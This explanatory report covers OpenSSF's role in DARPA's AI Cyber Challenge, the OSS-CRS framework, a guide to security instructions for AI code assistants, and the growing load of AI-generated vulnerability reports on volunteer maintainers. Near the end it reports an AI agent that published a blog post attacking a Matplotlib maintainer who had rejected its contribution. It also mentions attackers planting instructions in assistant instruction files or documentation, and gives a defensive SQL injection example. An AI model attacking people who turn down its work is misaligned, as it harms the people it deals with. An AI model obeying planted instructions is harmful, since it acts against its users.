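# OpenSSF and the Linux Foundation on AI-generated security fixes for open source

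## OpenSSF in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, and how its bugs and tools reached maintainers

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) is a cross-industry body that works on the security of open-source software. It belongs to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation that hosts shared projects such as the Linux kernel, Kubernetes and PyTorch. OpenSSF has worked on AI-written security fixes since 2023. It advised a US government competition for systems that write them, now hosts software that came out of that competition, and publishes guidance for developers who use AI to write or repair code.

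Member organisations, mostly companies, fund OpenSSF. They also help set its direction through its working groups, according to the Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Notes Quarter of Growth with New Members*. Alpha-Omega, a fund within OpenSSF, is funded separately, also by companies. AWS reports that the fund has made grants to open-source projects for four years, for things like full-time security engineers and audits.

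Security fixes go to a project's maintainers, often volunteers, who decide which changes to accept. By custom they owe outsiders very little. Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, describes an ordinary bug report or proposed change as "a present, not an obligation", which a maintainer is free to ignore. Valsorda once led security for the Go programming language and taught new colleagues that vulnerability reports were the exception. A researcher who finds an exploitable flaw reports it privately and keeps quiet until a fix is out, and in return the maintainers answer quickly, investigate and give credit.

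A vulnerability report goes through several steps before users get a fix. Someone triages the report, checking that the flaw is real, new and serious enough to act on, usually with a proof of concept, an input or small program that demonstrates the flaw. Someone writes a patch, a change to the source code that removes the flaw. A maintainer reviews the patch, merges it into the project's code and puts out a release, which users must then install. In its October guide to finding and fixing vulnerabilities with AI, OpenSSF (2026) divides the process further, with separate steps for removing duplicates, validating a finding and verifying the fix.

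Most of the work in handling a vulnerability report is assessing it. Stenberg (2026), who leads the widely used data-transfer tool curl, writes in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that assessing a report to curl takes "hours to days per issue", while the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the problem. A tool that writes patches therefore saves a maintainer little work unless it also triages reports correctly.

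### The competition

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) in August 2023 and ran it with ARPA-H, a sister agency for health research. Entrants had to build a cyber reasoning system (CRS), software that finds a vulnerability, confirms it and writes a patch without human help. OpenSSF joined at the start as "challenge advisor" to guide the teams (Linux Foundation, *OpenSSF to Support DARPA on New AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC)*, 2023). By December it had brought in Will Pearce and Nick Landers, two specialists in attacking AI systems. It said it would push for the results to be released as open source, make sure the scoring underwent adversarial testing, and give the teams feedback (OpenSSF, 2023).

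OpenSSF seems to have advised only the organisers during the contest, not the teams. Jeff Diecks, who led its work on the challenge, said on OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026) that this was to protect the integrity of the contest, and that OpenSSF had to introduce itself to the teams after the final. DARPA, however, credits it with helping participants too. OpenSSF influenced the contest through its rules. It held monthly meetings at which open-source leaders told the planners what maintainers would want, and it credits those meetings with the contest's emphasis on patching bugs as well as finding them. The rules also required anyone who took prize money to release their system as open source. In *AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) semi-final results from DEF CON 32 (2024)*, Wheeler, an OpenSSF employee who had worked on the challenge, was hopeful but guarded, writing that developers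 could use such tools "if they're good enough!!"

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of the final in *SoK*. Several of them competed and others worked for Kudu Dynamics, the company that organised the contest, so they had the complete database but also a stake in how the contest is seen. The organisers built 48 scored challenges from copies of 24 real projects, including curl and the network analyser Wireshark. The challenges contained 63 vulnerabilities, most of them handmade imitations of past flaws. Systems had to search an entire code base in 16 challenges and find what a given code change had broken in the other 32. Seven finalist systems ran for about 143 hours, each with $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. Trail of Bits (2025), the security firm that came second, says human interaction was "strictly prohibited".

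The organisers weighted each kind of submission by how much of a developer's time it would save or waste. An input that triggered a bug earned one or two points, and a working patch earned three to six. A system could also bundle its evidence for one bug, gaining up to seven points if it matched the pieces correctly and losing up to seven if it did not. Late submissions earned as little as half the points. A multiplier also cut the scores of inaccurate systems, but the penalty was mild. A system that was wrong half the time on a challenge lost 6 percent of its points there, and one that was right 40 percent of the time lost 13 percent. Theori took third place although only 31.7 percent of its patches were accurate, and the Fuzzing Brain team came fourth with 23.3 percent. Zhang and colleagues attribute both figures to bursts of bad submissions on one or two challenges, which is fair to the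 teams, though maintainers dread such bursts.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven teams' systems together found 54 of the 63 planted bugs (86 percent) and patched 43 (68 percent), up from 37 and 25 percent at the semifinal a year earlier. DARPA describes the 68 percent as a share of the bugs identified, but it is a share of all 63; the systems patched 80 percent of the 54 they found. DARPA first gave the number of planted bugs as 70 and later corrected it, but OpenSSF's report from the same month still has the old number. Trail of Bits on its own found 28 vulnerabilities and landed 19 patches.

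DARPA also put the average cost at $152 per competition task and compared this with bug bounties, the rewards companies pay outside researchers, which range from hundreds of dollars to hundreds of thousands. The comparison favors the AI systems because a bounty pays for an accepted bug, while the $152 covers only an attempt at a task and excludes the years of development and the time needed to review the output.

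Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary tools could handle about half of the contest's 63 planted bugs. Fuzzing, which runs a program on mutated inputs until something breaks, found 34 without any language model. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, correctly patched 33 when the researchers gave it the input that triggered each bug. The competing systems together found 22 planted bugs that the fuzzing runs had missed, many of which an input could reach only by satisfying a complicated format or a logical condition.

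### The real bugs

Because the challenges used real code, the systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. This was partly intended, since eight of the 48 challenges contained no planted bug and served only to test whether the systems could find unknown ones.

The sources disagree on how many bugs were found in the contest. In August 2025, DARPA counted 18, six in C code and twelve in Java, with 11 patches. Woeste, in *Hack to the Future*, an account on OpenSSF's blog, gives 27. Zhang and colleagues count 25 distinct vulnerabilities in ten projects, 12 of them patched. Nobody reconciles the three figures. Timing probably explains part of the gap, since DARPA published its number as the contest closed, before outside engineers had finished checking. Woeste also counts "issues" that engineers could reproduce, including some that turned out not to be security problems. The number of affected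 projects is unclear too, because Woeste names six and then gives an example from a seventh.

OpenSSF brought in the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), an open-source security organisation that employs Woeste, and OSTIF chose the firm Ada Logics for its experience with fuzzing and disclosure. Ada Logics reproduced each candidate bug over several rounds of testing, consulting the teams and Kudu Dynamics, before a report went to the project. According to Zhang and colleagues, the reports went by private email or security list, with the triggering input and advice on a repair, and the details stayed secret until a fix was out or 90 days had passed. Several reports included a patch that a competing system had written. Woeste says the organisers took this care because they did not want their findings to resemble the low-quality AI reports already flooding maintainers.

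A bug could be reproducible and still not matter. Apache POI, a Java library for reading Microsoft Office files, publishes a threat model, which states what the project treats as a security problem. It warns users to "Expect any type of Exception when processing documents," so a system that makes POI throw an exception has found documented behaviour. Other findings were out of date because the code had since changed. Google's OSS-Fuzz, a service that continuously fuzzes more than a thousand open-source projects, had already found one of the bugs, which the project had not yet fixed. Some projects fixed bugs before anyone reported them, probably because the teams had sent over their fuzzing harnesses (small programs that feed test inputs to a piece of code) before triage was complete, and the harnesses found the same bugs again.

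Woeste concludes that such systems may need to triage their own findings, reading a project's documentation to learn which bugs it accepts as security bugs before reporting any. That seems right, and it also shows that the contest defined a vulnerability very differently from maintainers, as roughly any input that makes the program misbehave. Woeste does not say how many of the machine-written patches the projects merged, which is the figure needed to judge the whole exercise.

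### From released code to usable tools

Two days before DARPA named the winners, Diecks (2025) wrote in *OpenSSF at DEF CON 33* that OpenSSF was working with DARPA and ARPA-H to release the winning systems, the infrastructure and the data as open source. It was also designing a programme to help open-source projects adopt them. Four of the seven systems came out on 8 August 2025. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* scheduled the other three for later that month and the data for October, but Zhang and colleagues, writing in 2026, were still waiting for DARPA's official release of the data.

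The first step toward adoption after the competition was a discussion group, OpenSSF's Cyber Reasoning Systems special interest group, which first met on 6 October 2025. It gives the former rivals a place to compare what they have found and how projects have received it. Projects had reacted badly to AI-written patches submitted without warning as pull requests, so members suggested first opening an issue that explains what the system found and how, with the patch attached for consideration.

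OpenSSF also received software. The Fuzzing Brain team donated its system, FuzzingBrain, and in April 2026 OpenSSF accepted OSS-CRS as a sandbox project, the entry level for its projects. Team Atlanta, which won the challenge, had built the OSS-CRS framework at Georgia Tech. In *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*, Diecks (2026) wrote that outsiders could hardly run the released systems, a problem the 2025 announcements had not mentioned, and presented OSS-CRS as the solution.

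In *OSS-CRS*, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026), who developed the framework, examined the code of all seven systems to find out why. Every team had written its system for the competition's Microsoft Azure cloud, which the organisers shut down after the final. The winning system, Atlantis, needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 tebibytes of storage. Each team had also built its own version of the same supporting software, such as tools for tracking language model costs, and had integrated its techniques so tightly that nobody could pair one team's bug finder with another team's patcher. Chin and colleagues conclude that all seven were "largely unusable" by outsiders. This slightly overstates the problem, since their own survey found that three teams had since released standalone versions and a fourth had written instructions for local use.

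OSS-CRS replaces the supporting infrastructure. A user writes one configuration file naming the systems to run and the limits on each, then runs three commands that prepare the systems, compile the target project and start the search, in that order. Any project already set up for OSS-Fuzz can serve as the target. Every system runs in its own container, a sealed-off software environment, with a fixed share of processor and memory. Its calls to language models pass through a gateway that refuses further requests once a budget in dollars runs out. The systems exchange results only through a shared folder, so one can try to patch a crash that another has found. To check a patch, the framework rebuilds the program, reruns the input that triggered the crash and then runs the project's tests.

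Chin and colleagues tried this with the bug-finding parts of Atlantis on eight projects, giving each campaign 24 hours and $50 for language models. The campaigns found ten previously unknown bugs, and the researchers read every patch before sending it on. Georgia Tech's *From Competition to Community* advertises the new Atlantis as compatible with laptops, but the machine in the published test had 32 processor cores and 128 gigabytes of memory, more than most volunteers have. A project also needs at least one fuzzing harness before OSS-CRS can work on it. OpenSSF's *Meeting Notes* (2026) record that by June 2026 the group was discussing a component that would generate harnesses.

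The group's other records show that OSS-CRS was still under construction. By April 2026 its developers had integrated the bug-finding systems of all the finalists, but they listed triage among the work still needed before deployment (OpenSSF notes, 20 April). Two weeks later they had added a triage mode that removes duplicate crashes, groups related ones and writes structured reports for the patching stage (OpenSSF notes, 4 May). This addresses part of the trouble Ada Logics ran into. It would not by itself catch the Apache POI problem, because that requires reading the project's own threat model. Woeste describes agents that can do that as still in development. In July, after a real bug hunt, a member reported that OSS-CRS fell short of a simple AI agent moving across many projects, because OSS-CRS could not carry knowledge from one project to the next, resume an interrupted campaign or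 choose its own targets (OpenSSF notes, 13 July).

### Who runs the tools

The systems have continued to find bugs outside the contest. The largest published tally is FuzzingBrain's *Impact at a Glance*, the team's own count up to February 2026. In the table, confirmed bugs include those already fixed, and the first row may overlap with the second.

| Campaign | Bugs | Projects | Confirmed by maintainers | Fixed |
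|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis on OSS-CRS (Chin and colleagues) | 10 | 8 | 4 (40%) | 3 (30%) |
| Team Atlanta with OSS-CRS (Woeste) | 25 | 16 | 17 (68%) | 9 (36%) |
| FuzzingBrain (FuzzingBrain) | 62 | 26 | 43 (69%) | 36 (58%) |

These rates are respectable for reports from strangers, and some of the unconfirmed bugs had not yet received a reply. FuzzingBrain's developers claim a false-positive rate below 5 percent, but they cannot yet know this because 19 of the 62 reports are unconfirmed. Two of their six fixes in the printing system CUPS appear, from the function names, to be in test code that users never run. A maintainer may also fix a bug by hand after reading the report, so a fixed bug does not always mean a merged AI patch.

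In each of these campaigns, the people who had built the system also ran it. DARPA encouraged this with funding. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the agency set aside $1.4 million after the final for teams that used their systems on important software, with up to $10,000 for each project. By March 2026 it had paid out $830,000 for 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 open-source and commercial projects. Critical infrastructure operators, whom DARPA had most wanted to reach, were slow to adopt the systems; Theori had signed fewer than five.

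There is very little evidence that maintainers run the tools themselves. Outsiders contribute code to OSS-CRS, including a group listed in the OpenSSF notes for 27 July as MIT LL, presumably MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, but that is development work. CUPS comes closest, because its maintainers welcomed FuzzingBrain's patches and its help in extending the project's fuzzing harnesses. The clearest statement comes from OpenSSF's chief technology officer, Christopher Robinson, who was still finalising a list of the systems to make available thirteen months after the final. In *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (2026), Robinson told Infosecurity Magazine, "We will probably offer upstream maintainers to use these tools".

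Maintainers are willing to use AI. Stenberg's project has added AI code analysers and review bots, and Valsorda argues that maintainers can now get help from a language model that they once needed from outside researchers. They may find a general model easier to use than a framework with containers and harnesses. The makers of the open systems respond that theirs cost far less. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits told Cybersecurity Dive that a company might spend $50,000 or more on a commercial model and find only trivial bugs, though his firm makes one of the alternatives.

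In the meantime, Diecks and Woeste both promise that OpenSSF will provide "human connectors" between the tools and the projects, who help check reports and patches before a maintainer sees them. Diecks justified this partly by a manual review of 630 AI-written patches, many of which were wrong despite passing every automatic test. This makes the Ada Logics arrangement permanent, but it is unclear whether it can grow. Akrites, a Linux Foundation coalition announced in June 2026 with Robinson as its technical head, is meant to expand it. Anyone who wants its help with a vulnerability must submit a patch, and its engineers are to validate the proof and the suggested fix before they approach the project. Ada Logics needed several rounds of testing to confirm 27 bugs, while Akrites had received thousands of reports two months after launch, about 30 percent of them duplicates by Robinson's estimate.

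## The 2025 guide to instructing AI code assistants

Few developers will ever run a cyber reasoning system, but many write code with an AI code assistant, a language-model tool that writes or edits code on request. *AI, Software Development, Security, Tips, and the Future (Part 1)* (Wheeler, 2025) cites a Stack Overflow survey in which 51 percent of professional developers used AI tools every day. OpenSSF (2025) wrote its *Security-Focused Guide for AI Code Assistant Instructions* for developers who use these assistants. The guide is dated 1 August 2025, and *New OpenSSF Guidance on AI Code Assistant Instructions* (Balter and Wheeler, 2025) announced it on 16 September. Avishay Balter, an engineer at Microsoft, led the work, with contributors from Microsoft, Google, Red Hat, the Linux Foundation and elsewhere.

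The guide is for people writing their own code. It is little help to a maintainer who receives a stranger's patch, because the maintainer cannot control what the stranger told the assistant. A project can keep an instruction file in its repository, where a contributor's assistant may read it, but the maintainer cannot tell from the patch whether the assistant followed the instructions.

### What the instructions contain

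An instruction file is a plain text file of standing instructions for the assistant. Claude Code reads one called CLAUDE.md, Codex reads AGENTS.md, and GitHub Copilot has an equivalent. The tool gives the model this text with each request so the developer doesn't have to repeat it, but the model can still ignore it. The file is also a target for attackers because it influences everything the assistant writes afterwards. OWASP, a non-profit best known for its Top 10 list of web security risks, warns in its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* that a malicious pull request, or the assistant itself, could change the file to plant lasting instructions.

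OpenSSF supplies about 900 words of sample instructions for developers to copy from. Under these instructions, the assistant should check the format and length of user input, and escape special characters before showing users' text on a web page. It must keep passwords and API keys out of the code, which should read them from environment variables or a secure vault. The code should log errors without revealing internal details to the user. When the assistant adds dependencies, the outside packages a program relies on, it should choose popular libraries, install them through the official package manager and specify their versions. OpenSSF advises developers to use only the instructions that apply to their project, because irrelevant ones can make the assistant write unnecessary or even incorrect code to guard against attacks that cannot happen.

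A database lookup shows how one of these instructions works. Suppose a developer asks for a Python function that finds a customer by email address. An assistant might produce this:

```python
def find_customer(db, email):
    query = "SELECT * FROM customers WHERE email = '" + email + "'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
```

The function works for ordinary addresses. But if a visitor enters `' OR '1'='1` as the address, the condition in the query becomes `email = '' OR '1'='1'`, which is true of every row, and the function returns every customer. This is SQL injection. The sample instruction against it is "Always validate function arguments and use parameterized queries for database access." An assistant that follows it would write something like this:

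```python
def find_customer(db, email):
    if len(email) > 254 or "@" not in email:
        raise ValueError("invalid email address")
    query = "SELECT * FROM customers WHERE email = ?"
    return db.execute(query, (email,)).fetchall()
```

The database now receives the query and the address separately and treats the address only as data. The check on the first line is a weaker defence because an attacker can easily include an @ sign, but the parameterised query would still prevent SQL injection. Neither version checks whether the person asking is allowed to see the customer's record. The sample has a separate instruction about access checks, but the assistant can apply it only if it has information about who is allowed to see what.

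### Checking the result

The guide also recommends having the assistant criticise its own work, a technique called recursive criticism and improvement. After the first answer, the developer enters "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer", then asks for a new version that fixes those problems. OpenSSF bases this advice on a 2024 study of GPT models by Tony and colleagues, who found that two rounds of this could cut the density of security weaknesses by up to a factor of ten.

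*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence that assistants can find flaws they have just written. When asked to review their own vulnerable code, current coding agents identified the flaw in 69.9 percent of cases. That is a good result for one extra prompt, though the agents missed about three flaws in ten. The test used only code known to be vulnerable, so the figure does not show how often a review would raise false alarms about sound code.

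OpenSSF suggests asking the assistant whether a specific piece of code has a specific kind of vulnerability and demanding evidence for the answer. This works best when the developer already suspects the flaw. OpenSSF also suggests telling the assistant to "run or simulate" security scanners and revise the code until it passes. This advice is weaker because a simulated scan is only the model's guess at what the scanner would report. Assistants that can run commands should run the real scanner.

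In The Stack's summary of the guide, the model is an assistant, the developer is responsible for any harm the model causes, and nobody should skimp on review and testing. The guide quotes the French and German cybersecurity agencies, which wrote that generated code "should generally be reviewed and understood by the developers". Understanding the code is a stricter standard than running its tests, and a developer who uses an assistant to work in an unfamiliar language may be unable to meet it.

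OpenSSF teaches the same principle in a free online course, LFEL1012, which takes about an hour. In *A New Course on Secure AI/ML-Driven Software Development* (2025), Wheeler writes that developers are "ultimately responsible for the software they develop". Unlike the guide, the course covers attacks on the assistant itself, such as malicious instructions hidden in documentation it reads. Its last part covers reviewing changes from other people as well as from an assistant, so it is more useful to maintainers.

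### Invented packages

Assistants sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. The guide cites a 2024 study by Spracklen and colleagues, who ran 30 tests in which models recommended 2.23 million packages. Of those recommendations, 19.7 percent were for packages that did not exist, with 205,474 different names among them.

An invented package name would normally cause an error when the developer tried to install it. But models often invent the same names, so an attacker can find out which ones recur, register them on a public index such as PyPI or npm, and upload malicious code under them. The next developer who follows the assistant's advice then installs the attacker's package without any error. Seth Larson, a security researcher, named this "slopsquatting", after typosquatting, in which attackers register misspelled versions of popular names.

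OpenSSF's sample tells the assistant not to add dependencies that "may be malicious or hallucinated". This instruction may help, because three of the four models that Spracklen and colleagues tested could recognise package names they had invented with more than 75 percent accuracy. That is still too unreliable to be the only defence. Checking that the package exists is not enough either, because an attacker may have published one under the invented name. Berkeley Lab advises its staff to check, before installing a package, that it belongs to the intended project and has plausible maintainers and download history.

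### Whether security instructions work

OpenSSF says it based its recommendations on expert opinion and the literature. The expert opinion seems to have come first, because Balter's first draft of the *Security-Focused Guide for AI Code Assistant Instructions* already gave most of the advice on what to put in the file and cited no studies.

Many of the studies cited in the guide's final version show that assistants write insecure code, but don't establish whether instructions prevent it. Pearce and colleagues found in 2021 that about 40 percent of 1,689 programs written by GitHub Copilot were vulnerable. In a 2022 experiment by Perry and colleagues, 36 percent of participants with an AI assistant wrote code vulnerable to SQL injection, compared with 7 percent of those without one. These results are dated, but in 2025 Vero and colleagues could still exploit around half of the correct programs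 that each model wrote.

Wheeler's article also cites a finding by the security company Veracode that 45 percent of AI-generated code contains vulnerabilities. On OpenSSF's podcast in October 2025, Wheeler described what appears to be the same study more narrowly. He said the researchers set tasks that could be done securely or insecurely, and the models wrote insecure code 45 percent of the time. The rate for ordinary code, much of which offers no such choice, could be quite different.

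*The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (Andročec, 2026) is the best test of the guide's approach so far. Claude Code and Codex, running Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, each built 100 web applications twice, once from a plain description and once with an added paragraph of security requirements. The paragraph resembles OpenSSF's sample and covers parameterised queries, input validation, storing secrets in environment variables and keeping internal details out of error messages. With it, security scanners reported about a third fewer problems, and serious findings in the applications' own code fell from 103 to 54.

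The security paragraph also roughly doubled the number of packages that the applications depended on, and serious warnings about those packages rose from 198 to 344. Some of the added packages had no purpose. Among comparable applications whose descriptions mentioned no users or accounts, 36 of 38 included a login or session package when the prompt had the security paragraph, against 17 without it. This supports OpenSSF's warning about irrelevant instructions. OpenSSF's advice to prefer popular libraries would probably not have prevented the new warnings, because one of the three packages behind them was bcrypt, a very popular package for protecting passwords. Naming suitable packages in the file looks more promising. The 12 applications that used only alternatives to those three had no serious dependency warnings, though the group is small and the packages were not assigned at random.

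Andročec counted scanner reports, and nobody confirmed that an attacker could exploit the reported flaws. Most of the improvement was in problems such as missing security headers and careless cookie settings. An instruction can fix these fairly easily, since they are much the same in every web application.

Results elsewhere vary with the model and the task. *Broken by Default* (2026) reports that security instructions lowered the share of vulnerable answers only from 64.8 to 60.8 percent, and hardly affected memory allocation errors. It used 50 prompts and older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Evaluating and Preventing Security Smells in AI-Generated Ansible Code* (2026) tested 16 models on writing server configurations. With detailed security instructions, four produced code that complied with a standard benchmark, and the best met 95 to 100 percent of its requirements, compared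 with 23 to 43 percent for code by human developers. The other twelve failed because they could not follow so many constraints at once. That is a good reason to follow OpenSSF's advice to keep instructions concise, and to avoid pasting in its entire 900-word sample.

Instructions are less effective when an assistant works on existing code. Sun and colleagues removed security-critical passages from real C and C++ projects and asked agents to write them again. They tested two versions of each project, one in which similar code elsewhere contained the necessary safety check and one in which it did not. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code 91 percent of the time when the check was present and 42 percent when it was missing. A general instruction to follow security best practices narrowed the gap but did not close it for any of the five models. Telling the agents to follow the repository's existing style,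 a natural instruction to include, widened it.

More specific security instructions can also make the code less likely to work. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave agents 186 feature requests from real projects in which human programmers had once introduced a vulnerability. The best agent, using Claude 4 Sonnet, produced working code for 57 percent of them, but only 11.8 percent of its solutions were secure. Naming the type of weakness to avoid made the code more secure, but the share of working solutions fell by seven percentage points.

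These last two experiments are the most relevant to security fixes, because a patch almost always changes existing code, and the code around a vulnerability may well repeat the same mistake. Andročec likewise expects security instructions to help most when an assistant writes a program from scratch, and warns against relying on them in place of review when it edits an existing one.

### Telling the model that it is an expert

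The 2025 guide generally advises against the common practice of telling the model that it is an expert when asking for secure code, because in some experiments this "often makes it perform poorly or worse". Wheeler said on the podcast that the practice works in many other fields, and guessed that expert work in those fields is easier to distinguish from other work.

The two studies behind this advice show less than the guide suggests. Tony and colleagues found that the expert persona left more weaknesses than any other technique they tried, but they excluded the plain prompt, which doesn't mention security, from that ranking. Dilgren and colleagues, in 2025, found no consistent improvement from persona prompts. Both results suggest that a persona is a poor choice, but neither, as the guide quotes them, shows that it makes code less secure than giving no security instruction.

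OpenSSF has since softened its position. In January, Wheeler (2026) wrote in *AI, Software Development, Security, Tips, and the Future (Part 2)* that developers should not "simply" tell an AI that it is a security expert, and referred them to the guide. In May, Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson (2026) wrote in the eBook *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* that a persona can help a model draw on relevant knowledge but is often not enough by itself. They recommend combining it with specific security material, such as the OWASP Top 10, and point readers to persona files that OpenSSF now publishes.

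The eBook still cites the same two studies and claims that a persona alone made results "actually less secure", though it says this may be less true of the newest models. It reports no new experiment to support the change. The combined approach is sensible and easy to try, but any benefit may come entirely from the security material.

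## Warnings about the review load on volunteer maintainers

While OpenSSF was advising developers on how to instruct their AI assistants, maintainers were complaining about AI-generated submissions. At first they complained mainly about AI slop, low-quality reports or code that the sender had not checked. The analyst firm RedMonk quotes Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation warning that wasting volunteers' time this way is "the surest way to burn out maintainers". Larson worried most about maintainers who dealt with such reports alone and did not know how common they were.

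### From false reports to too many real ones

In March 2026, Christopher Robinson of OpenSSF was still describing problems with both the quality and the number of bug reports. He estimated in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) that a popular project used to get two or three reports a week and a less popular one about one a month, but some projects were now getting hundreds at once. Many senders knew too little about the flaw to answer a maintainer's questions, which suggested that an AI had found it.

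In a statement that the Linux Foundation (2026) published the same month, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux kernel maintainer who works for the foundation, emphasized the quantity of AI-generated reports. He said that "overworked maintainers" needed help triaging and processing a growing number of them, but he did not call the reports false.

Later in the year Robinson told Infosecurity Magazine that the main problem had become the number of genuine findings. Robinson dated the change to spring 2026, when Anthropic released its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing and OpenAI started its own restricted programmes. In May Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, called the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers using the same AI tools were reporting the same flaws. The team behind OpenSSL, a widely used encryption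 library, said in August that its security inbox was receiving about 70 reports and enquiries a month, up from about nine.

curl had both problems within a few months. It used to pay a bounty, but Stenberg estimated that fewer than 5 percent of the reports sent in 2025 were legitimate, and ended the bounty in January 2026. According to Axios, curl stopped taking security reports for a month and then reopened through HackerOne, a platform for vulnerability reports, without offering money. Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, quotes Stenberg as saying by April that curl had "stopped getting AI slop security reports" and was receiving more and more good ones, nearly all of them found with AI.

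The end of the bounty and the improvement in AI models over the same months could both explain this, and curl's experience alone is not enough to separate the two causes. The good reports also take more work in one respect, because the team cannot dismiss them.

### What a report costs

Sending a report now takes very little effort, because anyone can set up OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, to search projects for bugs and submit reports on its own. In OpenSSF's May 2026 eBook, Aniszczyk and colleagues add that these tools seldom stop at one flaw but look for the same pattern throughout a code base, so a project may suddenly receive dozens or hundreds of reports with little explanation. The maintainer has to read all of them, although the sender spends only a few minutes on the work.

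Duplicate reports add to maintainers' work. Aniszczyk and colleagues describe a dozen people finding the same problem at about the same time because they run the same tools on the same public code. Confidential reporting makes duplicates harder to avoid, since a finder usually cannot see that somebody else has already reported the flaw. The maintainer must then compare reports that may describe one bug in different words.

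AI tools also rate flaws as more severe than they are. Severity depends on how people install and configure the software, which an outsider often does not know. Aniszczyk and colleagues give the example of an "amazing" finding that can be exploited only if the attacker already has full control of the machine or the user has chosen a configuration the project warns against. They note that human researchers exaggerated severity too, long before AI. A false alarm marked critical is particularly disruptive because the maintainer has to drop other work to look at it.

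Aniszczyk and colleagues estimate that a developer needs one to eight hours to review each vulnerability report. Twenty reports therefore take 20 to 160 hours, or four to 32 weeks for a volunteer with five hours a week to spare. If one report in twenty is valid, which is slightly better than curl's rate in 2025, the volunteer finds one real vulnerability in that time. If all twenty are valid, reviewing them takes just as long and the volunteer then has up to twenty flaws to fix.

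The eBook gives no source for the estimate. Robinson, one of its three authors, had given Axios a figure of two to eight hours in March, but that is hardly independent support. Stenberg's figure for curl is higher, at hours to days.

### The two surveys

The Linux Foundation published two surveys on AI in late 2026, and neither measures how many vulnerability reports volunteers receive.

The Linux Foundation's *Survey on Generative AI and Open Source Software Development* covered contributions to open-source projects in general. Red Hat sponsored it, with support from OpenSSF and others. The Linux Foundation invited anyone who contributed to or maintained open-source software, whether or not they used AI, and 234 people took part. It asked them how they used AI tools, how their duties were changing and how they felt about it. The invitation did not single out volunteers, so some respondents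 were probably paid for their work.

The Linux Foundation's *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time*, published in October, reports that 59 percent of maintainers said contributions had grown since the arrival of generative AI. Maintainers estimated that 25 percent of incoming pull requests (proposed changes to the code) were slop. In projects with more than 50 contributors, the figures were 69 and 31 percent. Carter, in *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era*, reports that 64 percent of maintainers in these large projects said AI-assisted contributions made reviews take longer. Maintainers in large projects worried most about burnout, while those in smaller projects worried most about code quality.

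People who used AI also said it cut their own review time by more than 40 percent. Reviews can still take longer overall, because the queue may grow even if each change is quicker to read. Zorz reports that about three in four maintainers used AI to help vet contributions, and about a quarter had no check for AI-assisted code.

The 25 percent is an estimate by maintainers, who may disagree about what slop is. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) examined pull requests that maintainers had flagged as slop. The number of these pull requests rose in mid-2025 and peaked in May 2026. Projects rarely merged them and typically closed them within three days, usually without giving a reason. The reasons maintainers did give ranged from a failed build to "looks AI to me", so some of the flagged code may have been sound. Contributors had disclosed their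 use of AI in only 14 percent of cases.

Ordinary pull requests seem to have improved later, if at all, than the vulnerability reports Robinson and Stenberg were talking about. The May peak came after curl had stopped receiving slop, and in the October survey a quarter of pull requests were still slop, months after the shift to valid findings that Robinson described.

The second survey, published in November as the Linux Foundation's *State of AI Impact on Software Security and Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), is mostly useful as evidence about organised security teams. Its 308 respondents worked on security in companies and open-source projects. The headline figures combine the two groups, so they are not findings about volunteers. Linux Foundation Research's *AI Security Survey* (2026), apparently the invitation to take part, listed the topics as current practices, preparedness, and the risks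 and opportunities of AI.

OpenSSF (2026) reports that 58 percent of the teams shipped code too fast for security reviews to keep up. False positives from scanning tools, not reports from strangers, had increased workloads by 30 percent. 82 percent of practitioners feared that relying too much on AI was weakening developers' security skills.

OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) reports survey findings on users of open-source software. Its author heads ActiveState, one of the survey's sponsors. Of the practitioners surveyed, 83 percent worried about the work that frequent component updates create, while 44 percent felt prepared for it. Their reasons for postponing fixes included the risk of breaking something (28 percent) and a lack of time (22 percent). If AI helps maintainers release more fixes, these teams will have more updates to test.

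### Rules for reports

The eBook advises maintainers to publish a security policy before reports arrive. The policy should explain how to report a flaw, preferably through a private channel, and list what a report must contain, such as the affected code, how an attacker could exploit it and perhaps a proposed patch. Evans (2026) writes in *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub* that more repositories are opening private channels and that researchers are using them "at record scale".

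Aniszczyk and colleagues also recommend a policy on AI contributions and a threat model. The threat model can simply answer four questions: what the project is building, how somebody could break it, what the project will do about that, and how well it did. It should also name the configurations the project does not support. A maintainer can then reject an irrelevant report by pointing to the document instead of arguing the case again.

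Few projects have rules on AI yet. Rudra (2026) reports in *Red Hat Funded a Report* that 35 percent in the October survey had a formal policy permitting AI contributions, and Zorz adds that about one in ten forbids them. Rules also work only if the sender reads them. AIxCC systems reported behaviour in Apache POI that the project's published threat model describes as normal. Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the Python plotting library Matplotlib, turned down an AI agent's contribution because the project did not accept contributions from agents. The agent reportedly published a blog post attacking Shambaugh, then apologised the next day and promised to read project policies in future.

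People who report vulnerabilities should, according to the eBook, send three things privately along with the description:

- a proof of concept, which shows the maintainer exactly what goes wrong
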